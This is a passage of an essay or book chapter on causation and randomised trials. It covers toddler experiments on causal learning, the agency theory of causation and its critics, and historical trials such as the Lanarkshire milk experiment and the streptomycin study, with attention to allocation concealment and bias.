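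Each child watched a block slide across a stage, apparently by itself, until it touched a base. A wire ran from the base to a toy plane, which then lit up and spun. After four repetitions, the block touched the base but the plane stayed still, and the researchers checked whether the child looked towards the plane in expectation. Sixteen of 18 toddlers, about two years old, and 16 of 18 preschoolers, nearly four, did so. Then an experimenter handed over the block and asked the child to make the toy go. Ten of those 16 preschoolers pushed the block to the base without further help, but none of the 16 toddlers did. With prompting, 14 toddlers pushed it, but none looked up to see whether the plane would start, while 14 of the 16 preschoolers looked up.

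Toddlers did much better if they had seen the experimenter's hand move the block, and 13 of 16 then pushed it and looked up at the plane. Other changes helped too. When the researchers attached the plane directly to the base, 11 of 16 toddlers succeeded. When the experimenter said that the block "can make it go", 8 of 16 did, or 10 of 16 if the later request used different words. After neutral remarks about the block, only one of 16 succeeded. Bonawitz and colleagues caution that they ran the experiments separately and did not assign children to them at random, so comparisons between experiments are less secure than those within them.

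A hidden assistant was moving the block with a lever and switching on the plane with a button. The block had no effect on the plane. The assistant caused both events, so they were related like the barometer needle and the storm. The toddlers who did not treat the block as a cause were right, though surely not because they had worked out what the assistant was doing.

The toddlers may have understood the connection but found it hard to act on. To check this, Muentener and colleagues measured only how long toddlers looked. A screen hid the block as it reached the base, then lifted to show whether the two were touching. Toddlers who had seen the block enter from offstage already moving looked longer at the combinations that made no physical sense, such as a spinning plane with a gap between block and base. Those who had seen the block start moving by itself didn't distinguish the combinations.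 A further experiment suggested why. When the researchers revealed a person's hand offstage, toddlers looked at it for about 10 seconds if the block had entered moving and about 18 if it had started by itself, as though only the second group found the hand surprising. The others had apparently assumed that somebody pushed the block.

Toddlers can learn what causes an effect by watching a person. In a 2012 study by Andrew Meltzoff, Anna Waismeyer and Alison Gopnik, two-year-olds saw an adult do the same thing with two objects, only one of which produced an effect some distance away. They then chose the right object and looked towards the effect before it happened. *Causal learning from probabilistic events in 24-month-olds* (Waismeyer, Meltzoff and Gopnik, 2015) reports experiments in which the effect happened only some of the time. An adult put each of two objects on a box six times. One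 object made a machine 30 centimetres away release a marble four times, and the other did so twice. Given one try, 23 of 32 toddlers picked the better object, when guessing would have produced about 16. In another experiment both objects released four marbles, but one needed six attempts and the other twelve. Toddlers again favoured the object with the higher success rate, so they were comparing rates, much as the investigators in a trial do.

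A person's involvement may make a connection look causal because people treat their own voluntary acts as interventions by default, as Woodward suggested in earlier work on the psychology of causal learning. A man who presses an unfamiliar switch and sees a lamp come on assumes that the switch turned it on, without asking whether something else both made him press the switch and lit the lamp. The assumption is usually correct, because whatever prompted him to press the switch rarely affects the lamp in any other way. People can easily make the same assumption about what others do.

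Rats may make a similar assumption. Bonawitz and colleagues describe rats that learned that a light came before a tone and also before food. When the rats heard the tone, they expected food, presumably because the tone suggested that the light had been on. But when a rat produced the tone itself by pressing a lever, it no longer expected food, just as someone who taps a barometer needle to "low" shouldn't expect a storm. Other researchers have disputed this interpretation.

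The default can go wrong. Bonawitz and colleagues mention a psychologist who, as a child, dropped a vase just before a citywide power cut and worried that she had caused it. It was a coincidence, which she could have confirmed by dropping another vase. A doctor who prescribes according to how ill patients are can't check so easily whether the treatment caused a recovery.

People's sense of having acted freely is also easy to influence. In *Mistaking Randomness for Free Will*, Ebert and Wegner (2011) asked students to press P or Q a hundred times, following prompts on a screen. For some students the prompts alternated between the two letters, and for others a computer picked each letter at random. Neither group had any choice about which key to press, but on a five-point scale of how freely they had chosen, students with random prompts averaged 3.81 and students with alternating prompts averaged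 3.41.

The same thing happened when people judged others. Online participants watched moving triangles and imagined that the triangles were aliens. Some triangles repeated one routine of nine moves, and others made the same nine moves in a newly shuffled order each time. Participants rated the shuffled triangles 3.36 for free choice and the repetitive ones 2.76. The gap was about as large when they could see from the start that the triangles would follow a marked path. Ebert and Wegner describe these effects as modest, and think that random behaviour seems free only if it also makes sense in its setting. The students had no more control over the random prompts than over the alternating ones, so the extra 0.4 points must have come from the lack of a pattern, and a die can produce a patternless sequence as well as a person can.

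## Must an intervention come from a free agent?

The toddlers who learned most from the sliding block had seen a person's hand push it, and adults usually assume that their own voluntary acts cause whatever follows. Some philosophers think causing and doing are linked by more than habits of learning. According to the agency theory of causation, we can explain what a cause is only by referring to what a free agent could bring about. A die is not an agent, so on this theory a roll might seem unable to count as an intervention, unless the agency of whoever threw it makes it one.

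### Causes as handles

In 1913 Bertrand Russell dismissed the law of causality as "a relic of a bygone age", because he thought physicists no longer looked for causes. Van Aken (2018), in *Causal Interactionism*, places the agency theory among the replies to Russell. R. G. Collingwood agreed in 1940 that it was nonsense to speak of causes as powers in nature independent of people. But doctors and engineers also use the word in a practical sense, for something that a person can use to produce or prevent a result. We can prevent scurvy by eating food that contains vitamin C, so a lack of the vitamin causes scurvy in this sense. Doctors could therefore still speak of causes even if physicists stopped doing so.

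In 1955, Douglas Gasking compared causal claims to recipes. We can make an iron bar glow by heating it, but we can't heat it by making it glow. So we say the heat causes the glow and not the reverse, even though the two appear together.

Georg Henrik von Wright made freedom an explicit part of his account of causation in 1971. He thought that establishing a causal connection requires an agent to bring about the starting state in a situation where it would not have arisen otherwise. Someone who lights the gas under a cold kettle, for example, knows that the water wasn't about to boil by itself. *The Agency Theory of Causality, Anthropomorphism, and Simultaneity* (Buzzoni 2014) quotes a passage in which he calls it misleading to say that causation presupposes freedom, but right to say that the concept of causation does. He argued that people grasp what causes are only through the idea of doing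 things.

### Menzies and Price's definition

Peter Menzies and Huw Price gave the agency theory of causation its best-known form in a 1993 paper, *Causation as a Secondary Quality*. They define one event as causing another if and only if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second.

They define "effective" using agent probabilities. The agent probability of a storm given a low barometer needle is the chance of a storm supposing somebody freely chose to make the needle low. If this is higher than the overall chance of a storm, the low needle is a cause of storms. If the two are equal, the needle and the storm are merely correlated. In the town with the taped needle, the agent probability is 16%, the same as the overall rate, so the low needle is not a cause of storms.

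The same test correctly counts the drug as a cause of recovery in the invented example with 400 pneumonia patients. When the doctors chose whom to treat, 220 of the 400 patients (55%) recovered, but only 50% of those on the drug did. If an agent gave the drug to people by a free act unrelated to how ill they were, 60% would recover, which is more than the 55% who recovered overall.

In this theory, a free act gives an event an "independent causal history". The needle normally moves because the air pressure changes, but when the child tapes it down, its position comes from a whim that has nothing to do with the weather. If storms still go with a low needle, the needle must be causing them. The theory therefore explains why experiments are so informative by appealing to the familiar experience of acting on purpose. It also explains why people care about the difference between causes and correlations,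 since only causes help someone who wants to change things.

### The comparison with colour

Menzies and Price's title refers to a traditional view of colour, on which an object is red if it would look red to a normal observer in standard conditions. The concept of red therefore involves a human response. Menzies and Price thought that causation similarly involves a human capacity, the capacity to act. They used the comparison to answer four common objections, and Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, revisits their answers and revises some of them.

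Critics complain that the theory confuses how we find out about causes with what causes are. Experiments are excellent evidence about causes, just as thermometers are excellent evidence about temperature, but few people would define temperature as whatever thermometers show. Menzies and Price reply that causation is more like colour. How things look to us is part of the concept of red as well as our evidence for it, and they think acting is part of the concept of causation in the same way.

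The definition also looks circular, because to bring something about is already to cause it. Menzies and Price answer that children learn the word "red" without a definition, by noticing what the red things people point at have in common. Similarly, everyone has experience from an early age of achieving one thing by doing another, and can learn from it what "bringing about" means without already having a word for causes.

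Causes that no agent can control are harder to account for. Friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, but nobody can move a continental plate. Menzies and Price say that seismologists can move the plates in artificial models, and that the real plates resemble the models in the essential respects. Woodward objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that small models often behave differently from the systems they represent, because processes that hardly matter in a laboratory become important over hundreds of kilometres. We can know that a model resembles the earth in the essential respects only if we know that the same causes are at work in both, and the theory was supposed to explain what that means.

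The last of the four objections is that a world without agents would have no causes, which is absurd, since an asteroid killed the dinosaurs long before there were people. Menzies and Price point out that nobody concludes that a world without observers would have no colours. Sunsets were red before any animal could see them, because we apply our present standard of redness when we describe the distant past. We can call the asteroid a cause in the same way, by applying our present standard of causation.

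Price still defends these replies, but now thinks the project works better as a kind of anthropology, an attempt to explain why creatures like us came to think and talk in terms of causes. The circularity is then harmless, because an anthropologist can use causal language to describe people who have none. Our ancestors had to be agents to acquire the concept of causation, but did not need to think of themselves that way.

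### Free acts that mislead

Woodward agrees that we can use causes to get results, but denies that an act's freedom is what lets us learn from it. Suppose an experimenter in the barometer town sets the needle by hand every morning for 100 days. She reads the air pressure from another instrument and freely decides to set the needle to match, and nothing in her past determines that decision. Storms come on 12 of the 20 days when she chooses "low" and on 4 of the other 80. The correlation is as strong as it was when the pressure moved the needle, and the needle still has no effect on the weather.

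Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, suggests letting a randomising device set the needle instead, provided the device has no causal connection with the pressure. If it set the needle to "low" on 50 of the 100 days, about 10 of those would be low-pressure days, with 6 storms, and about 40 would be other days, with 2 storms. That makes 8 storms in 50 days, or 16%, which is the overall rate, so the device avoids the error that the free choice produced.

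An agency theorist might also require the free act to be uncorrelated with the other causes of the outcome. Price hinted at this condition in 1991. Woodward replies that it has little to do with what anyone means by freedom, and that it still isn't enough because of the placebo effect. Suppose a doctor gives out a chemically useless pill, choosing patients without regard to how ill they are. Half would have recovered anyway, but the patients' knowledge that they are getting a new treatment raises the share to 55%. Getting patients to swallow the pill is then an effective means of helping them recover, so on Menzies and Price's definition swallowing it causes recovery, even though the drug itself does nothing.

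A die would do no better than the doctor here. The same 5 points would appear unless the other patients got a dummy pill.

Woodward's most realistic case is a badly designed trial in which the doctor isn't aware of doing anything wrong. Suppose the doctor tries to divide the 400 pneumonia patients arbitrarily but is unconsciously swayed by how ill they look. Of the 200 patients who get the drug, 120 are severe cases and 80 are mild. At the recovery rates given earlier, 48 + 64 = 112 of them recover, or 56%. In the untreated group, 24 + 84 = 108 of 200 recover, or 54%. The drug seems to raise the recovery rate by only 2 percentage points when it actually raises it by 10, even though all the doctor's decisions were voluntary.

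Freedom isn't necessary either. Suppose a worn spring snaps inside the barometer, and the needle drops to "low" and stays there for the rest of the season. Like the child with the tape, the broken spring has cut the needle off from the air pressure without affecting the weather. A gust of wind that jammed the needle would be less informative, because gusts tend to come with storms. Neither the spring nor the gust has a purpose, and we can tell which is an intervention by checking what else it is connected with.

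Strandin (2020) says in *Taking Control* that manipulations by agents and interventions overlap, but neither contains the other. He thinks this mismatch was the main fault of the older agency theories, because it left them without a condition that guarantees causation, as the experimenter with the barometer shows. Critics had mostly attacked the theories for being circular or too centred on human beings. In his view, repairing the fault makes them viciously circular, and he says the same of Woodward's theory when it serves as a definition of causation. He would keep part of Woodward's theory as an account of what we can infer from interventions, which is all a trial needs.

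### What the agent knew

An agency theorist has a good reply to the barometer case. The experimenter reads the pressure before she touches the needle. On a low-pressure morning, she knows that the chance of a storm is 60% whichever way she sets the needle. So from her own point of view, turning the needle does not help bring about a storm. Only an onlooker who sees the settings and the storms, but not her readings, would think it did. Menzies and Price define agent probabilities from the agent's perspective, so they can say that the onlooker has worked out the wrong probability.

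Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, mentions that Price and Ellery Eells used similar reasoning in the 1980s on a puzzle about rational decisions. Once agents take account of all their evidence, including their own inclinations, their choices should no longer seem to them to be correlated with things that the choices don't affect. Stern also reports that this reasoning does not work in every case. It fails for the doctor who is swayed unawares, because the doctor can't allow for an unnoticed inclination. The reply therefore defends the theory when the experimenter knows what she is doing, but not when the bias goes unnoticed, which is the kind of bias that trials most need to guard against.

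Another response is to set a stricter standard for free choice. Stern explores the common-sense idea that a choice is fully yours only if nothing beforehand inclines you towards one option. On this view, every option has the same chance just before a genuine choice. In the swayed doctor's trial, a severe patient had a 60% chance of getting the drug and a mild patient a 40% chance, so the doctor's choices were not genuine by this standard. A doctor who met it would give every patient a 50% chance, however ill they were, just as a fair die would.

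Stern does not insist that the view is true, and grants that people usually bring leanings from their upbringing, genes and personality to their decisions. Stern wants to improve a theory of rational decision, not to design trials. An agency theorist who borrowed the view could trust free choices to be unrelated to illness, but only by requiring them to behave like dice. The placebo effect would remain, because it comes from what happens after the choice.

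### Price's rejoinder

Price calls Woodward "entirely right" that not all free acts are interventions, but does not think this refutes the agency theory. He compares it with a story by the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars about John, who works in a tie shop and has to learn that ties can look a different colour under unusual lighting. John still judges colours by looking, but learns when to distrust how things look. People can likewise start by treating their own acts as a guide to causes and then learn to make exceptions for placebos and unconscious bias.

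Price's main argument is that our concept of cause still depends on our standpoint as agents, and that this dependence comes from what we can know before we act. Someone who is deliberating divides the world into matters that are up to her and matters she has to take as fixed. Whatever she knows, or could find out before choosing, counts as fixed, because it makes no sense to base a decision on something and also treat it as something the decision will settle. A nurse can look up yesterday's temperature, so she has to take it as fixed, but she can affect how warm the room will be in an hour by opening a window now.

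Most of what we can know about is in the past, and most of what is open to us is in the future, so we look for effects later than their causes. Price imagines agents in a region of the universe where physical processes run in the opposite direction in time. They would remember what we call the future and act on what we call the past. He thinks they would disagree with us about which events are causes and which are effects, and that neither side would be objectively right.

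Price compares the word "cause" with the word "foreigner". People on both sides of a border use "foreigner" in the same way, but apply it to each other. The people it refers to are real, and there are facts about how many there are and where they live, but who counts as a foreigner depends on who is speaking. A being without a tribe or country would have no use for the word, and Price thinks a being that never acted would likewise have no use for "cause".

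Woodward had argued that causal relationships would hold even if human beings had never existed. He called any other view "bizarre and magical", as though our interest in changing things could create a connection between them. Price's comparison partly answers this, because nobody thinks that borders bring people into existence. Price also argues that Woodward faces the problem of uncontrollable causes too, since he applies causal language to the inside of the sun, where nobody will ever intervene. Price thinks that whatever reasoning justifies this is also available to an agency theorist.

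In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward answers this kind of problem with the example of the moon and the tides. Perhaps no physical process could move the moon without also disturbing the tides in some other way, so nobody and nothing could carry out a clean intervention on it. Newton's theory still lets us calculate how the tides would change if only the moon's pull changed, and Woodward thinks that this is enough. An agency theorist could rely on Newton too, so Price's point seems to stand. But his argument gives no reason to think that agents have a special place in the physics, since both sides can use it.

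Van Aken argues that Woodward's theory relies on "mental agency", which includes deliberate reasoning, but not on bodily acts. This may be true of anyone who builds a causal model or asks what would happen if something changed. But the agents here are the investigators who interpret the results, so the argument has no bearing on whether the nurse or a machine should decide who gets the drug.

### Where the concept comes from

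Woodward himself gives human action a place in the history of the concept. In a passage Price quotes, he distinguishes three kinds of agent. An egocentric agent understands only that its own acts reliably have certain results. An agent with an agent causal viewpoint also understands that the same results follow when others act. An agent with a fully causal viewpoint understands that the same relationship can hold in nature when nobody acts. An ape that sees the wind shake fruit from a branch and then shakes the branch itself would have taken this last step.

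People need a fully causal viewpoint to learn from a randomised trial. An egocentric doctor could learn only from personal experience of prescribing the drug. A doctor with an agent causal viewpoint could also learn from colleagues' prescriptions, but not from patients whose treatment nobody chose. A doctor can conclude that prescribing the drug is a good idea from a trial that assigned it by dice roll only by seeing that the drug has the same effect whether a person or a die determines who gets it.

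The early stages may still explain how anybody reaches the last one. Gijsbers and de Bruin (2013), in *How agency can solve interventionism's problem of circularity*, think this explanation solves a real difficulty for Woodward. To find out whether X causes Y, we need an intervention on X, so we must already know that something causes X to change. To know that, we seem to need an earlier intervention, and so on without end. They compare this to a country where a law is whatever the legislature passes, and the legislature is whatever body the laws appoint. The definitions could be correct, but it would be a mystery how anyone could learn that something was a law.

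Gijsbers and de Bruin's solution is that children begin with a simpler notion of a cause, as something they can do to get a result. Children can apply this notion without knowing anything about interventions, and most of what they learn from it is true. It fails when they want to understand events that are not actions, so they replace it with a more general notion, roughly Woodward's, and keep most of their earlier discoveries. Gijsbers and de Bruin say that their sympathy for agency theories goes further than this, but their solution does not depend on that. It is compatible with the view that an intervention requires no agent, because children can reach the general notion through their own actions and then apply it where no one acts.

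Buzzoni thinks agency is more than a starting point. He defines a free action as one guided by an aim, and argues that scientists learn about causes by deliberately varying one thing to see what happens to another. In his words, "there is no experimenting without our free agency". He agrees that modern science was right to stop reading human purposes into nature, and says that a child of three or four already knows that the stone breaks the window, not the wish to break it. But he thinks another kind of anthropomorphism is unavoidable, because having the concept of a cause requires the ability to consider a possible action without carrying it out, and only beings with a body and a language can do that.

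Buzzoni rejects Woodward's separation of causation from human action, but he also thinks Price goes too far. When two agents with different standpoints disagree about what causes what, one of them may still be right, because both are talking about the same world and could in principle settle the matter. When the camper's match won't light, he says, our interests lead us to blame the damp rather than the chemistry of the match, but no preference can change how damp affects burning.

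Even if only agents could have the concept of a cause, they could still learn about causes from events that are not acts. Similarly, eclipses happen without anyone bringing them about, even though only creatures with a language can have the concept of an eclipse. Buzzoni's own description of an experiment allows for events that are not acts. The experimenter starts with a purpose and builds an apparatus, which then runs "impersonally", without further direction. A die that assigns patients to treatments fits this description.

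Price and Woodward therefore disagree about where the concept of a cause comes from and how much it still reflects our standpoint. They agree that the swayed doctor's choices are a poor guide to the drug's effect. Price's backward-living agents would interpret Maria's trial differently from us, but the nurse, the investigators and the patients all remember the past and not the future, so this difference does not arise among them.

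### Does nature have to be an agent?

Some philosophers of science define "intervention" so that it requires an agent. In *Intervention and Experiment*, Mikhalevich adopts a definition of an intervention as a deliberate, targeted disturbance that someone makes to a physical system in order to learn about it. She calls this a "thick" account and says it captures how people commonly use the word. She then considers the suggestion that nature sometimes intervenes, when circumstances happen to sort people or things much as an experimenter would.

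Mikhalevich argues that anyone who says this faces a dilemma. One option is to treat nature as an agent, which is implausible because natural events have no goals or intentions. The other is to remove the agent from the definition, but she thinks this reduces intervention to "mere causal influence". The same dilemma would apply to a die, which also has no intentions.

The second option has smaller drawbacks than she suggests, because Woodward's conditions rule out most influences as interventions without mentioning an agent. The table shows four ways of deciding which pneumonia patients get the drug. We assume that patients take what they are assigned, and that dummy pills keep patients and staff from knowing who is in which group.

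| What decides who gets the drug | Does a person pick the patients? | Does it influence who gets the drug? | Is it an intervention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor picks the sickest | Yes | Yes | No |
| A machine releases the drug when a patient's oxygen level falls | No | Yes | No |
| A clerk in another country picks from code numbers that are unrelated to the patients' health | Yes | Yes | Yes |
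| A die | No | Yes | Yes |

Each of these methods completely controls who gets the drug, so they would be equally good if an intervention were merely an influence. But the machine would mislead investigators just as the doctor would, because the oxygen level affects both the machine and the patient's recovery, whereas nothing that affects recovery influences the die. The clerk example shows that a person's choice can also be an intervention, as long as the person cannot respond to the patients' condition.

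Mikhalevich partly anticipates this. She says in one note that removing the agent would mean giving up the thick definition, even if what remained were more than mere influence, and in another that Woodward's theory doesn't require human agency. Both remarks are correct, and people who want to reserve "intervention" for deliberate acts can do so. They will then need another word for the events that reveal what a treatment does, because these include the die roll but not the doctor's deliberate choice of the sickest patients.

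Her main conclusion supports the case for the die. She argues that scientists can discover causes without intervening in the thick sense, and that control over competing explanations is what makes a study an experiment. Researchers can get this control by acting, by analysis or by luck. When John Snow investigated cholera in London, the water supply had already divided households in a nearly random way. She says the results would have been no different if Snow had personally supplied contaminated water to a random sample of people.

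### Somebody chose to roll the die

Somebody decided to run Maria's trial, wrote the rule that odd numbers get the drug, and asked a nurse to roll the die. So a defender of the agency theory could say that the roll is an intervention only because free agents set it going.

The trial designers' decisions are among the causes of Maria's getting the drug, since she would not have got it this way if nobody had held the trial. But Tom, whose roll was a four and who got the usual care, was in the trial because of the same decisions, under the same rule. Something that is the same for every patient can't explain a difference between two groups of patients. Maria got the drug and Tom didn't because their rolls came out differently, while the designers' decisions explain only why a die was rolled for each of them.

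The choice to hold a trial can affect recovery without biasing the comparison. Suppose the hospital hires extra nurses for the trial, which raises everybody's chance of recovery by 5 points. The recovery rate rises from 60% to 65% with the drug and from 50% to 55% without it, so the gap is still 10 points. If the extra nursing also makes the drug work better, perhaps because patients are less likely to miss a dose, the gap will be larger than 10 points. It will correctly measure the drug's effect on a well-staffed ward, but doctors on ordinary wards should expect a somewhat smaller effect.

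People in the trial differ from people outside it in whether the designers' decision applied to them, but also in many other ways, such as whether they were well enough to give consent. If investigators compared the trial's treated patients with patients at another hospital, the roll would no longer protect against these other differences, even though a free agent had chosen to roll.

The designers' motives don't matter either, as long as everyone follows the rule. Suppose the drug's manufacturer orders one trial hoping it succeeds, and a rival company orders another hoping it fails. If both use a fair die and the same rule, every possible division of the patients is as likely in one trial as in the other. The companies' wishes could bias the comparison only if someone acted on them patient by patient, for example by looking ahead to the next number before deciding whom to enrol.

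## Does it ever matter who or what does the assigning?

People sometimes let their hopes influence how they assign each patient, often with the best intentions, and then it can matter a good deal who or what decides.

It can matter who or what does the assigning, because of what the assigner knows and how people react to the assignment. A doctor or teacher who can see which people are likely to do well may let that influence who gets the treatment, like Woodward's doctor, who was unconsciously swayed by how ill patients looked. Patients or staff who know about an assignment may behave differently because of it, which changes the outcome by a route other than the treatment. Each breaks one of Woodward's conditions for an intervention, and neither depends on whether the assigner has a will.

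### Teachers who tried to be fair

In the 1920s, Scottish health officials wanted to know whether free milk at school would help children grow. *Influence of Amount of Milk Consumption on the Rate of Growth* (Orr, 1928) described a test in Scottish towns and Belfast in which some children got milk for seven months, while others got a biscuit or nothing. The children on milk grew about 20% faster.

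Leighton and Clark reported on a repeat of the test the following year. A doctor named Simpson asked headmasters to parade the children in their groups without telling him which group was which, and he ranked the groups by how well nourished they looked. In five of the six parades, the two milk groups came first and second, the biscuit group third and the children who got nothing last. The order was different in the sixth because the school had put its best-nourished children in the group without milk and given the milk to those who seemed to need it most.

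Something similar happened on a much larger scale in Lanarkshire in 1930, when about 10,000 schoolchildren received three-quarters of a pint of milk a day for four months. Another 10,000 in the same 67 schools received none and served as controls. The head teachers divided the children by ballot or alphabetical order. If this gave a group too many well-fed or ill-nourished children, they substituted others "to obtain a more level selection".

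William Gosset, a brewery statistician who published as Student, examined the results in *The Lanarkshire Milk Experiment* (1931). He called the substitutions a fatal mistake because they had made the groups less alike. At the start of the trial, the controls were ahead of the children on milk by about three months' growth in weight and four months' growth in height.

Chance is very unlikely to have produced this. Some schools gave raw milk and others pasteurised, so each age and sex had three groups to compare: raw milk, pasteurised milk and controls. Senn (2022), in *Student and the Lanarkshire milk experiment*, notes that the controls were the tallest at the start in six of the seven age groups of boys and all seven of girls. If each group were equally likely to be the tallest, the probability of the controls coming first in 13 or more of the 14 comparisons would be less than 1 in 100,000.

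Gosset supposed that the teachers felt the poorer children needed the milk more, and that they moved too many of them into the milk group without noticing.

This mattered because the staff weighed the children in their indoor clothes, first in February and again in June. Suppose that a better-off child wears a pound less clothing in June than in February, while a poor child, who owns fewer clothes, wears only half a pound less. If 60% of the milk group and 40% of the controls are poor, the clothing weight falls by an average of 11.2 ounces in the milk group and 12.8 ounces in the controls. The milk group then appears to gain 1.6 ounces more than the controls, even if the milk does nothing.

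The published results look as though this happened. The children on milk gained 8 to 10% more height than the controls, but 30 to 45% more weight. The advantage in weight was 9 to 13% among the younger children and 73 to 78% among the older ones, who seem to have taken off the most clothing. If the children had been assigned at random, the change of clothes would have affected both groups equally.

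The officials who ran the trial had noticed that the controls were bigger, but argued that this made no difference because a child's size at the start had little to do with how much the child grew over the four months. Gosset thought this might have been a good argument if the teachers had selected children by height and weight. But if they had selected by need, the milk went disproportionately to ill-nourished children, who would probably benefit more than their classmates. In that case, the difference in size was only a by-product of selecting by need, which nobody had recorded.

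The statistician Ethel Elderton (1933) tried to get a fair comparison from the experiment's record cards. She paired children on milk with controls of the same sex and height and nearly the same age and weight. For raw milk, she found only 61 to 74 pairs of boys in each age group, and the comparison left out the shortest, tallest, lightest and heaviest children. In every age group, the boys on raw milk still grew 0.06 to 0.23 inches more than their partners, while boys without milk grew about 0.72 inches. So the milk probably did some good, at least for boys of about average size. But two boys of the same height can come from homes with very different amounts of food, and the cards didn't record that. Senn doubts that any adjustment for what the cards do record could remove the bias.

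Gosset suggested a way to use the teachers' knowledge safely. They would sort the children into pairs of the same age and sex, as alike as possible in size and condition, and toss a coin to decide which child in each pair got the milk. To compare raw milk with pasteurised, he proposed doing the same with twins. He reckoned that 50 pairs of identical twins would give more reliable results than the 20,000 children had, at 1 or 2% of the experiment's £7,500 cost.

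This advice is more compatible with Gosset's opposition to randomised field plots than it seems. An experimenter who lays out strips of barley in a fixed pattern chooses the pattern in advance and does not move particular strips out of sympathy.

### Envelopes that nobody could see into

The British trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, which Bradford Hill helped to design, kept the people who knew the patients away from the assignments. John Crofton, who ran the trial's branch at a London chest hospital, describes the procedure in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* (Crofton 2004). Britain could afford only a little of the new drug, so a committee decided to test it on patients aged 15 to 30 with a severe form of the disease. Half would get streptomycin and bed rest, and half would get only bed rest, the standard treatment.

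The Medical Research Council's *Streptomycin treatment of pulmonary tuberculosis* (1948) became a landmark partly because it set out in detail the precautions taken when assigning patients to treatments. A consultant with a patient who seemed suitable sent the details to a national office. If the office accepted the patient, staff opened the next envelope in a numbered series for that hospital and sex. The envelope had only the hospital's name on the outside, and inside was a card marked S for streptomycin or C for control. The order of the cards came from a table of random numbers. The office therefore decided whether a patient was suitable before anybody knew which treatment that patient would get.

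After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died, as had 15 of the 52 on bed rest alone. If the drug had made no difference to anybody, fewer than 1 in 100 random divisions of the patients would have put so few of the 19 deaths in the streptomycin group. The drug's advantage didn't keep growing, because the bacteria became resistant to it. Over the next six months, 8 more patients died in the streptomycin group and 9 more in the other group. By the end of the year, 22% of the patients on streptomycin had died, compared with 46% of the others.

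Allocation concealment means hiding the next assignment from the people who enrol patients. Alternation, a simple method that doctors had often used before, shows why this matters. The first patient gets the drug, the second gets usual care, the third gets the drug, and so on. Nothing about a patient decides whether their place in the queue is odd or even, so alternation seems as fair as rolling a die.

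If treatments alternate, a doctor who knows what the last patient got also knows what the next one will get. In the invented pneumonia example, the drug raises recovery from 30% to 40% in severe cases and from 70% to 80% in mild ones, and half the patients who arrive are severe cases. When the next place is for the drug, the doctor enrols whoever comes in. When the next place is for usual care and a severe patient comes in, the doctor is reluctant to deny them the drug, and half the time treats them outside the trial and waits for another patient.

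Severe cases then make up half of the drug group but only a third of the usual-care group. Recovery is 60% in the drug group and 56.7% in the usual-care group, so the drug seems to add 3.3 percentage points instead of 10. Every patient has received the treatment that the alternation rule prescribed. The doctor has influenced only who joined the trial and when.

A random sequence is no better than alternation if the people enrolling patients can read it. If the investigators pin a list of random numbers to the wall of the ward, a doctor can see which treatment comes next and delay or turn away patients accordingly. A list from a computer formula works, even though the formula fixes every number in advance, provided the people enrolling patients can't see or work out what comes next.

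People can also undermine random assignment by overriding the result of a sound chance device. In an American trial of a hormone treatment for newborns, around 1950, staff assigned each baby's treatment by drawing a white or blue marble from a jar. The head nurse once shook the jar, looked away and drew a marble, as instructed. She didn't like the colour, so she put it back, shook the jar again and drew one she liked.

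Some fixed sequences have advantages, which is partly why they attracted investigators. Suppose patients who arrive later in the winter are steadily sicker. With the sequence ABBAABBA, where A is the drug and B is usual care, patients 1, 4, 5 and 8 get the drug and patients 2, 3, 6 and 7 get usual care. Both sets add up to 18, so the two groups arrive equally late on average. Strict alternation gives 16 and 20, which puts the usual-care patients one place later on average. Randomising in pairs, with a coin deciding who goes first, balances the arrival order only in the long run. Senn points this out but still considers random pairs the only one of the three methods worth using where blinding matters, because the other two are so easy to guess.

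Even when patients are randomised in pairs, doctors can predict the second assignment in each pair if they know the trial uses pairs and can see what each patient gets. If the first patient gets the drug, the second must get usual care. Investigators often deal with this by randomising patients in blocks of varying size instead, so that nobody can tell where a block ends.

### How much does poor concealment distort results?

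Schulz and colleagues (1995), in *Empirical Evidence of Bias*, looked for the effects of poor concealment in 250 published trials, mostly about pregnancy and childbirth. The trials came from 33 reviews, each of which pooled trials of a similar treatment, so the researchers could compare well-concealed trials with badly concealed ones within each review. They measured effects as odds ratios. The odds of dying, for example, are the number who die divided by the number who survive, and the odds ratio is the odds in the treated group divided by the odds in the untreated group.

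Trials with inadequate concealment gave odds ratios that were on average 41% more favourable to the treatment than those of well-concealed trials. For trials whose reports were unclear about concealment, the figure was 30%. If a useless drug were tested on a disease that kills half of untreated patients, a 41% bias would make the drug appear to cut deaths from 50% to about 37%.

Later estimates are much smaller. *Influence of Reported Study Design Characteristics on Intervention Effect Estimates from Randomized, Controlled Trials* (Savović et al., 2012) combined several collections of this kind, covering 1,973 trials. Inadequate or unclear concealment exaggerated the benefit by about 7% on average, which would make the useless drug appear to cut deaths from 50% to about 48%.

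The exaggeration was greatest for outcomes that somebody has to judge, such as pain. The usual explanation, that doctors steer frail patients away from the new drug, does not easily explain this pattern, because steering would distort death rates at least as much as pain scores. So part of the difference between the trials probably came from another factor that often accompanies poor concealment, such as assessors knowing which patients had received the drug.

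Nobody randomly assigned trials to have good or bad concealment, so these comparisons are themselves open to confounding. An average can also hide opposite biases. A doctor who wants the new drug to succeed may save it for the healthiest patients, while one who pities the sickest may give it to them instead. If both kinds of doctor are common, their biases partly cancel out across 1,973 trials, but someone relying on a single trial could still be misled.

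CONSORT 2025, the current version of the main international guideline for reporting trials, asks authors to state who generated the random sequence and how, what hid it (such as a central computer or numbered, opaque, sealed containers), and whether the people who enrolled or assigned participants had access to it. The guideline mentions opaque containers because staff can hold a thin envelope up to the light. Readers can then judge whether anybody could have seen the next assignment, although the guideline can't ensure that the staff followed the plan.

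### Students who chose for themselves

In Lanarkshire, teachers' choices distorted the comparison. *Can Nonrandomized Experiments Yield Accurate Answers?* (Shadish, Clark and Steiner, 2008) measured how far people's own choices do so. It recruited 445 American psychology students for a short training session in either mathematics or vocabulary and randomly assigned them to one of two studies. In one, 235 students were randomly assigned a type of training, and in the other, 210 students chose for themselves.

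The two studies were otherwise the same. All the students took the same tests beforehand, sat through the same sessions and took the same tests in both subjects afterwards. Any systematic difference between the two studies' results therefore had to come from how the students ended up in their sessions.

In the study where students chose their own training, the mathematics training appeared 25% more effective than in the randomised study, and the vocabulary training 9% more effective. We would expect this if students who like mathematics tend to choose it and also do better in a mathematics test.

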